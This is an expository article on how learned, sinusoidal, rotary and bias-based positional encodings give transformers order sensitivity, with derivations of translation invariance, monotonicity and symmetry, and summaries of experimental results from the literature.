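# How learned, sinusoidal and rotary positional encodings shape order sensitivity and translation invariance in transformers

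## Why does a transformer need to be told the order of its input?

A transformer is a neural network that processes all elements of a sequence at once and relates them to one another through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses some form of it.

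Older networks for text captured word order through the way they computed. A recurrent network processes one word at a time and updates an internal state at each step, so it always processes the third word after the second. A convolutional network slides a small window along the text, which ties each word to its neighbours. A transformer does neither. This makes it quick to train, because the hardware can process all positions in parallel, but it also removes the structure that carried order in the older networks. A position encoding is any mechanism that restores order by giving the transformer information about where each token is.

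### Attention, step by step

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model looks up a learned vector for each token. Write xᵢ for the vector at position i, and stack the n vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix X. Attention multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares the query of one token with the key of another:

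sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

This is the attention score of token i for token j, and d is the number of dimensions in a query. Without the division, the scores would grow with d and training would slow down. Next comes the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores of one query and divides each by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form:

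Attn(X) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A transformer runs several such operations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The original model had eight heads of 64 dimensions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and these two steps make up a layer. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers in each half of their model. A residual connection around each step adds the step's input to its output, so information in the input vectors can pass up through the stack.

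### Dog bites man

The formula for the score uses i and j only to label two vectors, not as numbers in the calculation. Suppose that in "dog bites man" the query of "dog" scores 2 against its own key, 1 against the key of "bites" and 0 against the key of "man". The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we reverse the sentence to "man bites dog", the word "dog" moves from first place to third, but its query and the three keys are the same vectors as before, so the scores, the weights and the output for "dog" do not change. The same holds for the other two words. Attention therefore produces the same three output vectors for both sentences, in a different order, and none of them contains information about who bit whom.

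The general form of this property is permutation equivariance: shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way.

Attn(PX) = P · Attn(X)

Here P is any permutation matrix, a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column, which reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the proof line by line. A shuffled input PX yields queries PQ, keys PK and values PV. The product of queries and keys becomes PQ(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ, which is the original score matrix with its rows and columns shuffled in the same way. The softmax acts on each row separately, and the weight it gives an entry doesn't depend on the entry's position in the row, so the original weight matrix A becomes PAPᵀ. Multiplying by the shuffled values gives PAPᵀPV. Since PᵀP is the identity matrix, this equals PAV, the original output reordered.

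Adding layers does not make the model sensitive to order. Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) point out in *Position Information in Transformers*, a survey of more than thirty encoding methods, that every other operation in the layer treats each position separately, so the equation holds for the whole stack. Many papers call this "order invariance", which is slightly loose, because shuffling the words shuffles the outputs in the same way. The output for each word stays the same, as does any average over all words, so a classifier that averaged the final vectors would have to give both dog sentences the same label.

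Translation suffers clearly when a transformer lacks position information. In *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) trained an English-to-German model with and without it. The model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 25.8 with position information and 12.5 without. They also varied how finely the model could distinguish distances. In the coarsest setting, the model could tell only whether another token came before, after or at the same position, yet it scored 25.5. Knowing the direction to another token therefore provided most of the benefit, at least when several layers could combine this information.

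### What the causal mask changes

The proof assumes that every token may attend to every other. That is true of a bidirectional encoder such as Google's BERT (Devlin et al., 2018), which learns to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. A decoder such as OpenAI's GPT models learns to predict the next token, and it would learn nothing if it could attend to later tokens. It therefore applies a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Devlin et al. described BERT and the first GPT as nearly identical in architecture apart from this masking.

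A causal mask makes a transformer sensitive to word order even without positional encodings. In "dog bites man", a causal model computes the output for "bites" from "dog" and "bites". In "man bites dog", it computes it from "man" and "bites", so the two outputs differ. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) proves that if shuffling the input reveals a token that the mask had hidden from a query, the output for that query changes. The last token attends to all the earlier tokens as an unordered collection, so its output in the first layer doesn't depend on their order. Its output in the second layer does, because the vectors it receives there already depend on what preceded each word.

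Tsai and colleagues also measured the effect of removing position information on German-to-English translation. Their full model scored 34.71 BLEU. Without position information anywhere, it scored 14.47, a drop similar to the one in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. But when they removed it only from the attention among the decoder's own tokens, where the causal mask applies, the score fell only to 34.49. The large drop came from the parts without a mask, above all the encoder, which received the source sentence as a bag of words. So the claim that "attention ignores order" applies fully to BERT but only partly to GPT. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) raises the question of whether a causal model needs an explicit encoding at all, which a later section discusses.

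### Absolute and relative position

An absolute position encoding labels each token with its own position, such as 2 or 137. In a relative encoding, position affects the attention score only through the offset j − i, the signed distance from the query's position i to the key's position j.

Dufter and colleagues illustrate the difference between absolute and relative positions with "The cat chased the dog" and "Suddenly, the cat chased the dog". If the comma counts as a token, the addition moves "cat" from position 2 to 4 and "chased" from 3 to 5. The absolute position of every original word changes, although the meaning hardly does, while the offset from "chased" to "cat" remains −1. With absolute labels, a model has to learn from data that positions 2 and 3 relate to each other as positions 4 and 5 do, whereas a relative encoding has this built in.

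### Three places where position can enter

*Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) sorts positional encodings by whether they change the input vectors, the attention score, or the geometry of the queries and keys.

The oldest method adds a position embedding pᵢ to the token's vector xᵢ before the first layer. The embeddings can come from a learned table with one row per position, or from fixed sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Both encode absolute position. A learned table has no rows beyond its last position, so it fixes the maximum input length, whereas the waves can supply a vector for any position. Either way, position and content share the same vector, so the attention values carry position too. Higher layers receive position information only through the residual connections.

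Other schemes leave the input alone and change the score in every layer. Shaw and colleagues learn a vector a for each offset and add it to the key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · (kⱼ + a(clip(j − i, c))) / √d

The clip function limits offsets to the range −c to c, which leaves 2c + 1 vectors to learn. Because the query multiplies a, a word's content can influence how strongly it attends to each offset. Adding a second set of vectors to the values did not change translation quality when the model already used the first set.

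Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, reduced the vector to a single number in their T5 model. Each head h learns one number for each range, or bucket, of offsets:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bₕ(bucket(j − i))

T5 sorts the distances between tokens into 32 buckets, which are narrow for nearby tokens and widen logarithmically up to a distance of 128. All greater distances share one bucket. Each head learns one number per bucket, and all layers share these numbers, so the scheme adds 32 parameters per head. A single layer cannot distinguish a distance of 200 from one of 300, but later layers can become somewhat sensitive to long distances by combining local information.

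ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, learns nothing. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a fixed penalty that grows in proportion to distance:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − mₕ (i − j)

ALiBi is designed for causal models, where j never exceeds i. The slope mₕ differs between heads. With eight heads, it halves from one head to the next, from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a key ten tokens back, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the score, which divides the ratio of that token's attention weight to the current token's by about 150. The shallowest head subtracts 0.04, which reduces the ratio by about 4%. ALiBi therefore favours recent text, strongly in some heads and barely in others. Unlike Shaw's vectors, both ALiBi and the T5 bias apply the same preference whatever the words are.

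The third option, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. Each rotated vector carries an absolute position, but the dot product of a query and a key depends on position only through the offset between their tokens, because only the difference between their angles remains. Like the T5 bias and ALiBi, RoPE adds no positional information to the values.

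How much it matters where position information enters the model depends on the task. Tsai and colleagues compared sinusoidal vectors added to the input with two relative schemes, Shaw's and Transformer-XL's. On translation, the three scored within half a BLEU point of one another. The differences were large on next-word prediction over Wikipedia text, where perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) was 30.97 for the added vectors, 27.56 for Shaw's scheme and 24.10 for Transformer-XL's.

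### From sinusoids to RoPE

Vaswani and colleagues tried both sinusoidal and learned position embeddings in 2017 and found nearly identical results. They chose the sinusoidal version because it might work on texts longer than those in training. BERT and the GPT models up to GPT-3 used learned embeddings instead.

Relative schemes became more popular over the same years. With relative encodings, Shaw and colleagues' larger models beat the sinusoidal baseline by 1.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation and 0.3 on English-to-French. Adding the sinusoidal vectors back did not improve the scores further. Transformer-XL adopted a relative scheme in 2019 because it reuses its memory of one stretch of text while reading the next. With absolute positions, the fifth token of the old stretch and the fifth token of the new one would both be labeled 5.

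By 2021 length had become the main concern, and the hope that sinusoidal encodings would let models handle sequences longer than those in training had turned out to be mostly wrong. Press and colleagues trained language models on stretches of 512 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The sinusoidal model stopped improving about 20 tokens past its training length and began to get worse after 50. RoPE, which had appeared earlier that year, kept improving for about 200 extra tokens and the T5 bias for about 600, although the T5 bias at least halved training speed in their implementation. ALiBi's performance peaked at roughly twice the training length and was still good at 10,000 tokens.

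Although those results favored ALiBi, most developers settled on RoPE, first in GPT-J, an open-source counterpart to GPT-3, and then in Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. The open-weight models MPT and BLOOM used ALiBi. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, attributes RoPE's adoption to its explicit dependence on offsets and its better handling of length than learned tables. The survey adds that later techniques for rescaling the rotations let RoPE models overtake ALiBi on long texts, provided the models can be trained a little further. According to Li, RoPE also fits into fast attention code more easily than schemes that handle every pair of tokens separately, because it keeps the standard product of queries and keys.

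Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, lists the move from absolute to rotary encoding (RoPE) among the few visible changes to a design that has stayed much the same since GPT-2 in 2019. RoPE still leads, but developers have lately begun to apply it more sparingly. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 rotate only some of the dimensions of each query and key. Gemma 3 varies the speed of rotation between layers, and Command R7B and SmolLM3 leave some layers with no explicit encoding; *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) groups such models as hybrids. Kimi K3 has dropped explicit position encoding from its attention layers and relies on recurrent layers to track order, the kind of component that the transformer was designed to replace.

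## What do translation invariance, monotonicity and symmetry mean for a position encoding?

In *On Position Embeddings in BERT*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2021) proposed three properties to describe more exactly how position encodings differ: monotonicity, translation invariance and symmetry. They note that no standard set of properties exists.

### The three definitions

All three are properties of a function φ(x, y) that measures how close positions x and y are once the model has encoded them. A higher value means closer. The usual choice is the dot product of the two position vectors, but φ can also be the attention from one position to another.

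Monotonicity means that closeness falls steadily as distance grows:

φ(x, x + m) < φ(x, x + n) whenever m > n

If position 10 has a closeness of 0.9 to position 11, 0.7 to position 12 and 0.4 to position 13, the encoding is monotone over that stretch. It would not be if the closeness to position 13 were 0.8.

Translation invariance means that closeness stays the same when both positions shift by the same amount:

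φ(x, x + m) = φ(y, y + m) for all x, y and m

If positions 10 and 12 have a closeness of 0.7, so must positions 200 and 202. Some papers call this shift invariance.

Symmetry means that the order of the two positions makes no difference:

φ(x, y) = φ(y, x)

If φ(10, 12) is 0.7, then by symmetry φ(12, 10) is also 0.7. Under translation invariance, φ(12, 14) is 0.7 too, so position 12 is equally close to the positions two places before and after it.

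Whether a property holds depends on φ as well as on the encoding. If a model encodes each position as its number and φ is the negative distance −|x − y|, all three properties hold. If φ is instead the product xy, only symmetry holds. Translation invariance fails because positions 3 and 5 give 15 while positions 50 and 52 give 2,600, and monotonicity fails because position 3 comes out closer to 6 than to 5. If the encoding is a clock hand that turns 30 degrees per position and φ is the dot product, closeness depends only on the angle between two hands, so it is translation invariant and symmetric. It is not monotonic, because closeness falls for the first six steps and then rises until the hand is back where it started after twelve.

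### Why one might want them

The case for monotonicity is that neighbouring words are more likely than distant ones to determine a local meaning together. This is only a tendency, since a pronoun can refer to a name many sentences earlier.

Translation invariance has a stronger justification, because a word's absolute position is often arbitrary. BERT reads pairs of sentences, and its training procedure cuts tokens from the beginning or end of a pair that is too long. Wang and colleagues give three valid versions of one training example, in which the sentence "I think, therefore I am" starts at position 9, 10 or 7. One exception is the first position, where BERT always places a special marker. BERT bases its classifications on the vector there, so that position has a fixed meaning.

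Symmetry is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues included it because dot products are symmetric, but their results on language tasks are slight evidence against it. Reversing "man bites dog" gives "dog bites man" and preserves every distance between the words. A bidirectional model whose encoding depended only on distance, not direction, would therefore compute the same vector for each word in both sentences, as it would with no position encoding.

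A causal mask prevents this confusion by hiding later tokens, but direction matters in causal models too. In Pythia-410m, an open model that uses RoPE, some heads give their highest scores to the token just before the current one. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) describes an experiment that removes the part of RoPE's score that distinguishes before from after, which makes the score's dependence on position symmetric. The heads that carry this directional part needed it to attend to the right position.

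### From position vectors to attention scores

Translation invariance can hold between position vectors, in attention scores, or in the behaviour of the whole model. Invariance at one level does not ensure invariance at the next.

At the level of vectors, φ compares the encodings of two positions before the model processes them. At the level of scores, translation invariance means that the attention score between two words must not change when both move k places in the same direction. A model that adds position embeddings to its input multiplies the sum by learned query and key matrices before computing attention scores, which can destroy an invariance that the position vectors had. RoPE avoids this problem by rotating queries and keys after applying those matrices. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) shows that a common shift leaves RoPE's scores unchanged, but a further linear map after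 the rotation generally breaks the invariance.

Translation-invariant scores leave few options if position may act only through linear transformations of the queries and keys. A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street worked out why. Multiply the query at position i by a matrix F(i) and the key at position j by a matrix G(j). Position then enters the score through the product F(i)ᵀG(j), which must depend only on the offset, so call it A(j − i). Without loss of generality A(0) is the identity, which makes F(i)ᵀ and G(i) inverses of each other. It follows that

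A(a) A(b) = F(0)ᵀG(a) · F(a)ᵀG(a + b) = F(0)ᵀG(a + b) = A(a + b)

A shift of two places followed by a shift of three must therefore equal a shift of five. If A also varies continuously, these matrices form a one-parameter group and always have the form A(t) = exp(tM) for some fixed matrix M. This form allows rotation as in RoPE, exponential decay, the two combined, no positional effect, and some odd cases that involve polynomials in the distance. It also allows exponential growth with distance, which is useless in practice.

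ALiBi is one of the polynomial cases, once each query and key has extra coordinates. *Group Representational Position Encoding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to derive both RoPE and ALiBi as exact special cases of one framework. The argument does not cover schemes, such as T5's learned numbers, that add an arbitrary function of the offset to the score.

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Continuous-Time Linear Positional Embedding for Irregular Time Series Forecasting*, make the stronger claim that monotonicity and translation invariance together force the position vectors to follow a straight line, p(x) = kx + b, when closeness is measured by distance. Their proof works only in one dimension, because it treats the length of the difference between two vectors as the difference itself. In three dimensions, the helix (cos x, sin x, x) is a counterexample. The squared distance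 between the vectors for two positions l apart is 2 − 2 cos l + l², which doesn't depend on x and always grows with l.

### From attention scores to the whole model

People who call a model translation invariant may mean that its answer stays the same under any of three changes. Suppose a passage contains the answer to a question that follows it.

| Change | Offset from question to passage | Text the question can attend to | Does a purely relative encoding guarantee the same answer? |
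|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the same text | Same | Same | Yes |
| Put other text in front | Same | More | No |
| Move the passage, keep the question in place | Different | Same text, rearranged | No |

Renumbering changes only the position labels, for example by giving a sentence of n tokens positions 101 to n + 100 instead of 1 to n. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) uses this test, called a phase shift, because placing a sentence later in a real text would mix the effect of its position with the effect of the words before it. GPT-2, which has a learned position table, made its best predictions with the original numbering for more than 70% of the test sentences.

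A purely relative encoding passes the renumbering test by construction. Renumbering changes neither the word vectors nor the offsets between positions, so the first layer's scores and outputs stay the same. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same reasoning applies there and in every later layer.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, tested this on 33 public models, using the kinds of shift that occur when software pads a text on the left or reuses stored computations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 40 of 948,000 answers changed across the 21 models with RoPE or ALiBi, while the twelve models with learned tables lost between 13 and 52 percentage points of accuracy at a shift of 256. In bf16, a common 16-bit format with lower precision, the ALiBi models lost 28 to 36 points at a shift of 1,024. These models all belong to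 the BLOOM family, whose code computes the penalty from absolute positions, so rounding errors grow with the position number and can break the invariance that ALiBi guarantees mathematically.

Putting other text in front of a question and passage preserves the offset between them, but the added tokens take some of the attention weight. Even meaningless filler does this, because the softmax divides by a sum over all visible tokens. Under a causal mask, that sum has two terms at position 2 and a hundred at position 100, so if all scores were equal, a token's weight on its predecessor would fall from 1/2 to 1/100. Where scores fall quickly with distance, the sum levels off and the effect fades. With ALiBi's steepest slope and equal content scores, a token's weight on itself is 0.62 at position 2 and approaches 0.39 at later positions.

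*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) identifies this sum as one of two ways in which absolute position enters RoPE models. The other is through the residual connections. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on that token alone, and later tokens can use it as a reference point. Renumbering changes neither the number of visible tokens nor the first token's vector, so a model can pass that test perfectly and still respond to where something is in a text.

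An experiment with machine translation models shows the gap between the two tests. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) shifted all the position numbers in each training example by the same random amount, so that a model with sinusoidal vectors would learn to rely on offsets. Renumbering then left the model's internal vectors almost unchanged. The learned invariance also carried over, though not completely, to ten-sentence inputs whose first sentence was moved to the end. The BLEU score for that sentence fell from 28.5 to 27.1, compared with a fall from 28.8 to 20.7 with ordinary training.

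Adding text before a question can have little effect on large language models. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports almost flat accuracy for most models when shuffled passages from books preceded a question. Flat accuracy doesn't establish invariance, because some answers can change from right to wrong while as many others change from wrong to right.

Moving the passage while the question stays in place changes the offset between them. A relative encoding makes scores depend on that offset, so it gives no reason to expect the same answer. Moving text also changes what surrounds it, but Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of distance by keeping the position numbers of the first part of a prompt and raising all later ones, which widened the gap without inserting a token. A gap of 64 positions changed accuracy by up to 44 points, and answers changed under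 learned tables, RoPE and ALiBi alike. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) uses a more natural version of this test, with whitespace between the evidence and the question. A separate run puts the whitespace before the evidence, which keeps the evidence and the question together.

### Measuring the properties

Real encodings rarely satisfy a property exactly, so researchers measure how nearly they do. Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, start from a table of the dot products between all pairs of position embeddings. If the embeddings are translation invariant, this is a Toeplitz matrix, which is constant along each diagonal. Their measure is the share of the variation in the table that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix explains:

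R² = 1 − RSS / TSS

RSS is the sum of squared differences between the table and the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix, found by replacing each entry with the average of its diagonal. TSS is the sum of squared differences between the entries and their overall average. For example, in a table with rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 4, 3) and (0, 3, 4), the main diagonal and the corners fit perfectly, but the two diagonals next to the main one each contain a 2 and a 3, which average 2.5. RSS is therefore 4 × 0.25 = 1, TSS is 20.2, and R² is 0.95.

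Wennberg and Henter examine attention scores after replacing every word vector with the average over the whole vocabulary, so any remaining variation comes from position. Ruscio and colleagues go further by using real text. They first fit one free value per offset, which amounts to fitting a Toeplitz matrix, and then test how much more of the variation in the scores the absolute positions explain. Adding absolute positions raised R² by 0.05 to 0.24 in the most affected head of each of three models.

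Wang and colleagues instead use what they call identical word probing. They feed BERT a text of one repeated word, record the attention in the first layer, and average it over 300 randomly chosen words. Since every token has the same content, any pattern in the attention must come from position. They then compute an indicator for each property, where 0 means the property holds perfectly.

- For translation invariance, they divide the average variance within each diagonal of the attention matrix by the variance of the whole matrix. This equals 1 − R², so the table above would score 0.05.
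- For monotonicity, they move outwards from each token in both directions and count the share of pairs in which the farther token receives more attention than the nearer one. Weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give one wrong pair out of three, or 0.33. A random order gives 0.5 on average.
- For symmetry, they average the absolute difference between the attention from i to j and the attention from j to i.

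They also report a direction balance, the ratio of attention on preceding tokens to attention on following tokens, where 1 means the two are equal.

These indicators can be misleading. A BERT trained without any position encoding scores 0.99 for translation invariance, close to the worst value, although it treats all positions nearly alike. This is probably because its attention hardly varies, so the indicator divides one tiny number by another. The symmetry indicator is not scaled this way, so even small values can matter in long texts. Across 500 tokens, attention weights average 0.002, so a difference of 0.001 is half the average weight. Averaging over heads can also hide direction. If one head attends to the previous token and another to the next, their average is symmetric although neither head is. Wennberg and Henter found heads of both kinds in ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT.

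## What do sinusoidal encodings guarantee, and what is lost inside attention?

When the closeness of two positions is measured by the dot product of their sinusoidal vectors, as defined in the original transformer, it is exactly translation invariant and symmetric, and it decreases monotonically over short distances. But attention multiplies the vectors by learned matrices before taking a dot product, and these matrices can preserve those properties, destroy them or make the result depend on which position comes first.

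### The formula and the reason for it

Vaswani and colleagues build the position vector pᵢ for position i from pairs of numbers. Pair t contains

sin(ωₜ i) and cos(ωₜ i), where ωₜ = 10000^(−2t/D)

D is the number of dimensions in the input vectors, 512 in their model, so t runs from 0 to 255. Each pair has a frequency ωₜ and behaves like a clock hand of length 1 that turns ωₜ radians per token. The fastest hand completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens and the slowest in about 60,000.

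Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoidal encodings because they hypothesised that a transformer would easily learn to attend to tokens at a given offset. They reasoned that, for any fixed k, the vector at position i + k is a linear function of the vector at position i, and a transformer consists largely of linear functions.

### Why a shift is a rotation

The proof needs only the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. For one pair with frequency ω:

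sin(ω(i + k)) = cos(ωk) sin(ωi) + sin(ωk) cos(ωi)

cos(ω(i + k)) = −sin(ωk) sin(ωi) + cos(ωk) cos(ωi)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) collects the four coefficients into a 2×2 matrix, which contains k but not i. It is a rotation through the angle ωk, so the same rotation takes position 3 to position 5 and position 200 to position 202. For the whole vector, place these small rotations along the diagonal of a large matrix R(k) and fill the rest with zeros. Then

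pᵢ₊ₖ = R(k) pᵢ for every position i

Li points out that the sine alone would not be enough. A sine wave passes through 0.5 both on the way up and on the way down, so its current value does not determine its value one token later. The cosine shows whether the sine is rising or falling.

### Closeness between position vectors

Multiplying two pairs with the same frequency gives

sin(ωi) sin(ωj) + cos(ωi) cos(ωj) = cos(ω(j − i))

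and adding up all the pairs gives the dot product of the two position vectors:

pᵢ · pⱼ = ψ(j − i), where ψ(m) = Σₜ cos(ωₜ m)

The dot product depends on the positions i and j only through their offset, so it is translation invariant. It is also symmetric, because cos(−a) equals cos(a). In *TENER*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019) prove both properties and treat the second as a defect, since the dot product reflects how far apart two tokens are but not which comes first. The squared distance between two position vectors carries the same information as their dot product. All position vectors have the same length, so this squared distance is D − 2ψ(j − i), which shrinks exactly when the dot product grows.

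Monotonicity is harder to satisfy. Each cosine falls only until its clock hand has made half a turn, and then it rises again. With eight dimensions, the four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001:

| Offset m | cos(m) | cos(0.1m) | cos(0.01m) | cos(0.001m) | ψ(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.54 |
| 3 | −0.990 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.96 |
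| 6 | 0.960 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 3.78 |

The encoding six places away is closer to a given position's encoding than its immediate neighbour's is, because the fastest sine-cosine pair has almost completed a cycle. The slowest pair contributes almost nothing to the difference at these offsets.

Larger models have many more frequencies, which do not all complete a cycle at the same offset. Wang and colleagues calculate that with BERT's 768 dimensions, ψ falls steadily up to an offset of about 50. Past 50, ψ has small ripples but continues to decline overall, from about half its maximum at an offset of 50 to about a quarter at 500, so their conclusion that the encoding is insensitive to longer distances is too strong. Distant positions are hard to tell apart more because ψ declines slowly than because it stops being strictly monotonic.

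The translation invariance holds only between position vectors. A shift in position rotates every sine-cosine pair, but *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) notes that this does not make the whole model respond consistently to shifts.

### Four terms in one attention score

The first layer receives xᵢ + pᵢ, the sum of a word vector and a position vector. Let W_Q and W_K be the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. The score depends on them only through the product M = W_QᵀW_K:

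√d · sᵢⱼ = (xᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (xⱼ + pⱼ)

= xᵢᵀM xⱼ + xᵢᵀM pⱼ + pᵢᵀM xⱼ + pᵢᵀM pⱼ

The first term compares the two words regardless of their positions. The second measures how strongly the word at i attends to position j, whatever word is there. The third measures how strongly position i attends to the word at j, and the fourth compares the two positions.

The two mixed terms depend on absolute position. For a given word, xᵢᵀM pⱼ is a weighted sum of sines and cosines of j, which is a Fourier series, as Wang and colleagues observe. With enough suitable frequencies, such a series can approximate any continuous function on an interval. The model could therefore learn to make a word attend more to, say, the first ten positions of a text. Shifting the text would then change the word's scores even though every offset stayed the same.

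Several later designs remove or rebuild these terms. Dufter and colleagues describe a method that drops both mixed terms and gives the fourth term its own matrices, so that words and positions no longer share M. DeBERTa, a variant of BERT, drops the term that compares positions and makes the mixed terms depend on the offset. Transformer-XL keeps four terms but replaces pⱼ with a sinusoidal vector for the offset and pᵢ with learned vectors that are the same at every position, so the score no longer depends on absolute position.

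### Which matrices preserve the guarantee

If M were the identity matrix, the fourth term would be ψ(j − i) and all the properties above would carry over. But M cannot be the identity for any single head in the original model. Each head's queries and keys have 64 dimensions, so M has rank at most 64, while the identity on 512 dimensions has rank 512.

A simple choice of M can destroy the invariance. Suppose M keeps the sine of a pair with frequency 0.1 and discards everything else. The fourth term becomes sin(0.1i) sin(0.1j), which is 0.78 for positions 10 and 12 but −0.01 for positions 30 and 32. The offset is 2 in both cases. Written as a sum, the product is

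½ cos(0.1(j − i)) − ½ cos(0.1(i + j))

and its second part depends on where the two tokens are.

The rotation matrices show which choices are safe. Moving both tokens k places changes the fourth term from pᵢᵀM pⱼ to pᵢᵀR(k)ᵀM R(k) pⱼ. For these to be equal at all positions, M must satisfy

M R(k) = R(k) M for every k

In other words, shifting and then applying M must have the same effect as applying M and then shifting. Because the pairs all turn at different speeds, this holds only if M keeps the pairs separate and does nothing to each pair except rotate and scale it. The block for pair t then has rows (aₜ, −bₜ) and (bₜ, aₜ), and with m = j − i the fourth term becomes

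pᵢᵀM pⱼ = Σₜ [aₜ cos(ωₜ m) + bₜ sin(ωₜ m)]

A head with 64 dimensions can keep at most 32 of the 256 pairs in this way, since each pair takes up two dimensions, but which pairs it keeps and how much weight each receives can be learned. If a head keeps only pairs with frequencies below 0.01, its fourth term can fall steadily for more than 300 tokens, so M can either lengthen or destroy the monotonic range.

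These matrices make only the fourth term translation invariant. The sinusoids occupy all 512 dimensions, so any direction a head uses to compare words also contains some positional information, and the mixed terms change when the text shifts. Strictly, a head's whole score can be translation invariant only if the head ignores the words. In practice, about a quarter of the pairs turn by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) over 100 tokens, so a head that compares words in those 128 dimensions would pick up little change in position in a text of that length.

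Researchers disagree about how much of the guarantee survives in trained models. Yan and colleagues plotted the fourth term for two random choices of M, found no clear pattern with distance, and concluded that attention loses the sinusoids' sense of distance. Wang and colleagues question this conclusion. They computed the fourth term from the first-layer matrices of four trained BERT models, averaged it over many heads, and still found a slight effect of distance. Neither result settles the matter for sinusoidal models. The random matrices show only that the architecture alone doesn't preserve the property, and training may move the matrices towards a form that does. The BERT models used learned position tables, so their matrices were trained with learned vectors rather than sinusoidal ones.

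### How the matrices can restore direction

The coefficients bₜ in the formula above multiply sines, which change sign when the offset does. If every bₜ is zero, the fourth term gives the same score to a token three places back and one three places ahead; otherwise, the scores can differ. M can therefore make the fourth term sensitive to direction, although the dot product of the raw vectors is not.

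The clearest case is M = R(1), which moves the key's position vector one place forward before the comparison:

pᵢᵀR(1) pⱼ = pᵢ · pⱼ₊₁ = ψ(j + 1 − i)

This is largest when j = i − 1. In the eight-dimensional example, the previous token scores 4.00, the current token 3.54 and the next token 2.56, so the head can distinguish the previous token from the next one even though both are one place away. Multiplying M by a larger number would put more of the attention weight on the previous token after the softmax. But, as with the vectors themselves, the score does not fall steadily with distance from its peak, and the token seven places back scores 3.78, more than the current token.

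Training may not produce such matrices. In the BERT that Wang and colleagues trained with fixed sinusoids, first-layer attention, averaged over heads, was split almost equally between earlier and later tokens.

Yan and colleagues built direction into TENER, a transformer for named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations in a text. Direction matters there because the words before "Inc." probably name a company, while a place or a time is more likely after "in" than before it. TENER gives each offset its own sinusoidal vector and compares the query with that vector directly, without first multiplying it by a learned key matrix. The vectors for three places back and three places ahead have identical cosines and opposite sines, so a query can easily distinguish them. On six datasets, TENER outperformed the recurrent networks then standard for the task.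 It also dropped the division of attention scores by √d, which made attention more concentrated, so its advantage over an ordinary transformer doesn't measure the effect of direction alone.

### Learning the frequencies

The proofs don't depend on the number 10,000. For any frequencies, ψ is a sum of cosines of the offset, so translation invariance and symmetry hold between the vectors. The frequencies affect only the range over which ψ falls steadily. Wang and colleagues therefore let BERT learn its frequencies, starting from the standard values. This adds 384 parameters to a model of about 110 million.

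Training generally lowered the frequencies, but they stayed close to their starting values. Lower frequencies make the encodings of distant positions more alike. Models tuned to find the answer to a question within a passage had a longer monotonic range than models tuned to classify sentences.

The gains were small. The table shows averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs. GLUE is a collection of classification tasks. SQuAD is a test of finding answers in passages, and its second version includes unanswerable questions.

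| Sinusoidal position vectors | GLUE average | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequencies | 80.5 ± 0.71 | 89.45 ± 0.07 | 76.12 ± 0.48 |
| Learned frequencies | 80.6 ± 0.29 | 89.65 ± 0.11 | 77.24 ± 0.43 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement on all three, but the difference on GLUE is well within the variation between runs. The gain of about 1.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 is more convincing. A small gain is to be expected if M can already reweight the pairs, since learned frequencies then help mainly where no existing pair has a suitable speed. *LeRoPE* (2026) applies the same idea to rotary encoding.

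### Why training might favour matrices that respect shifts

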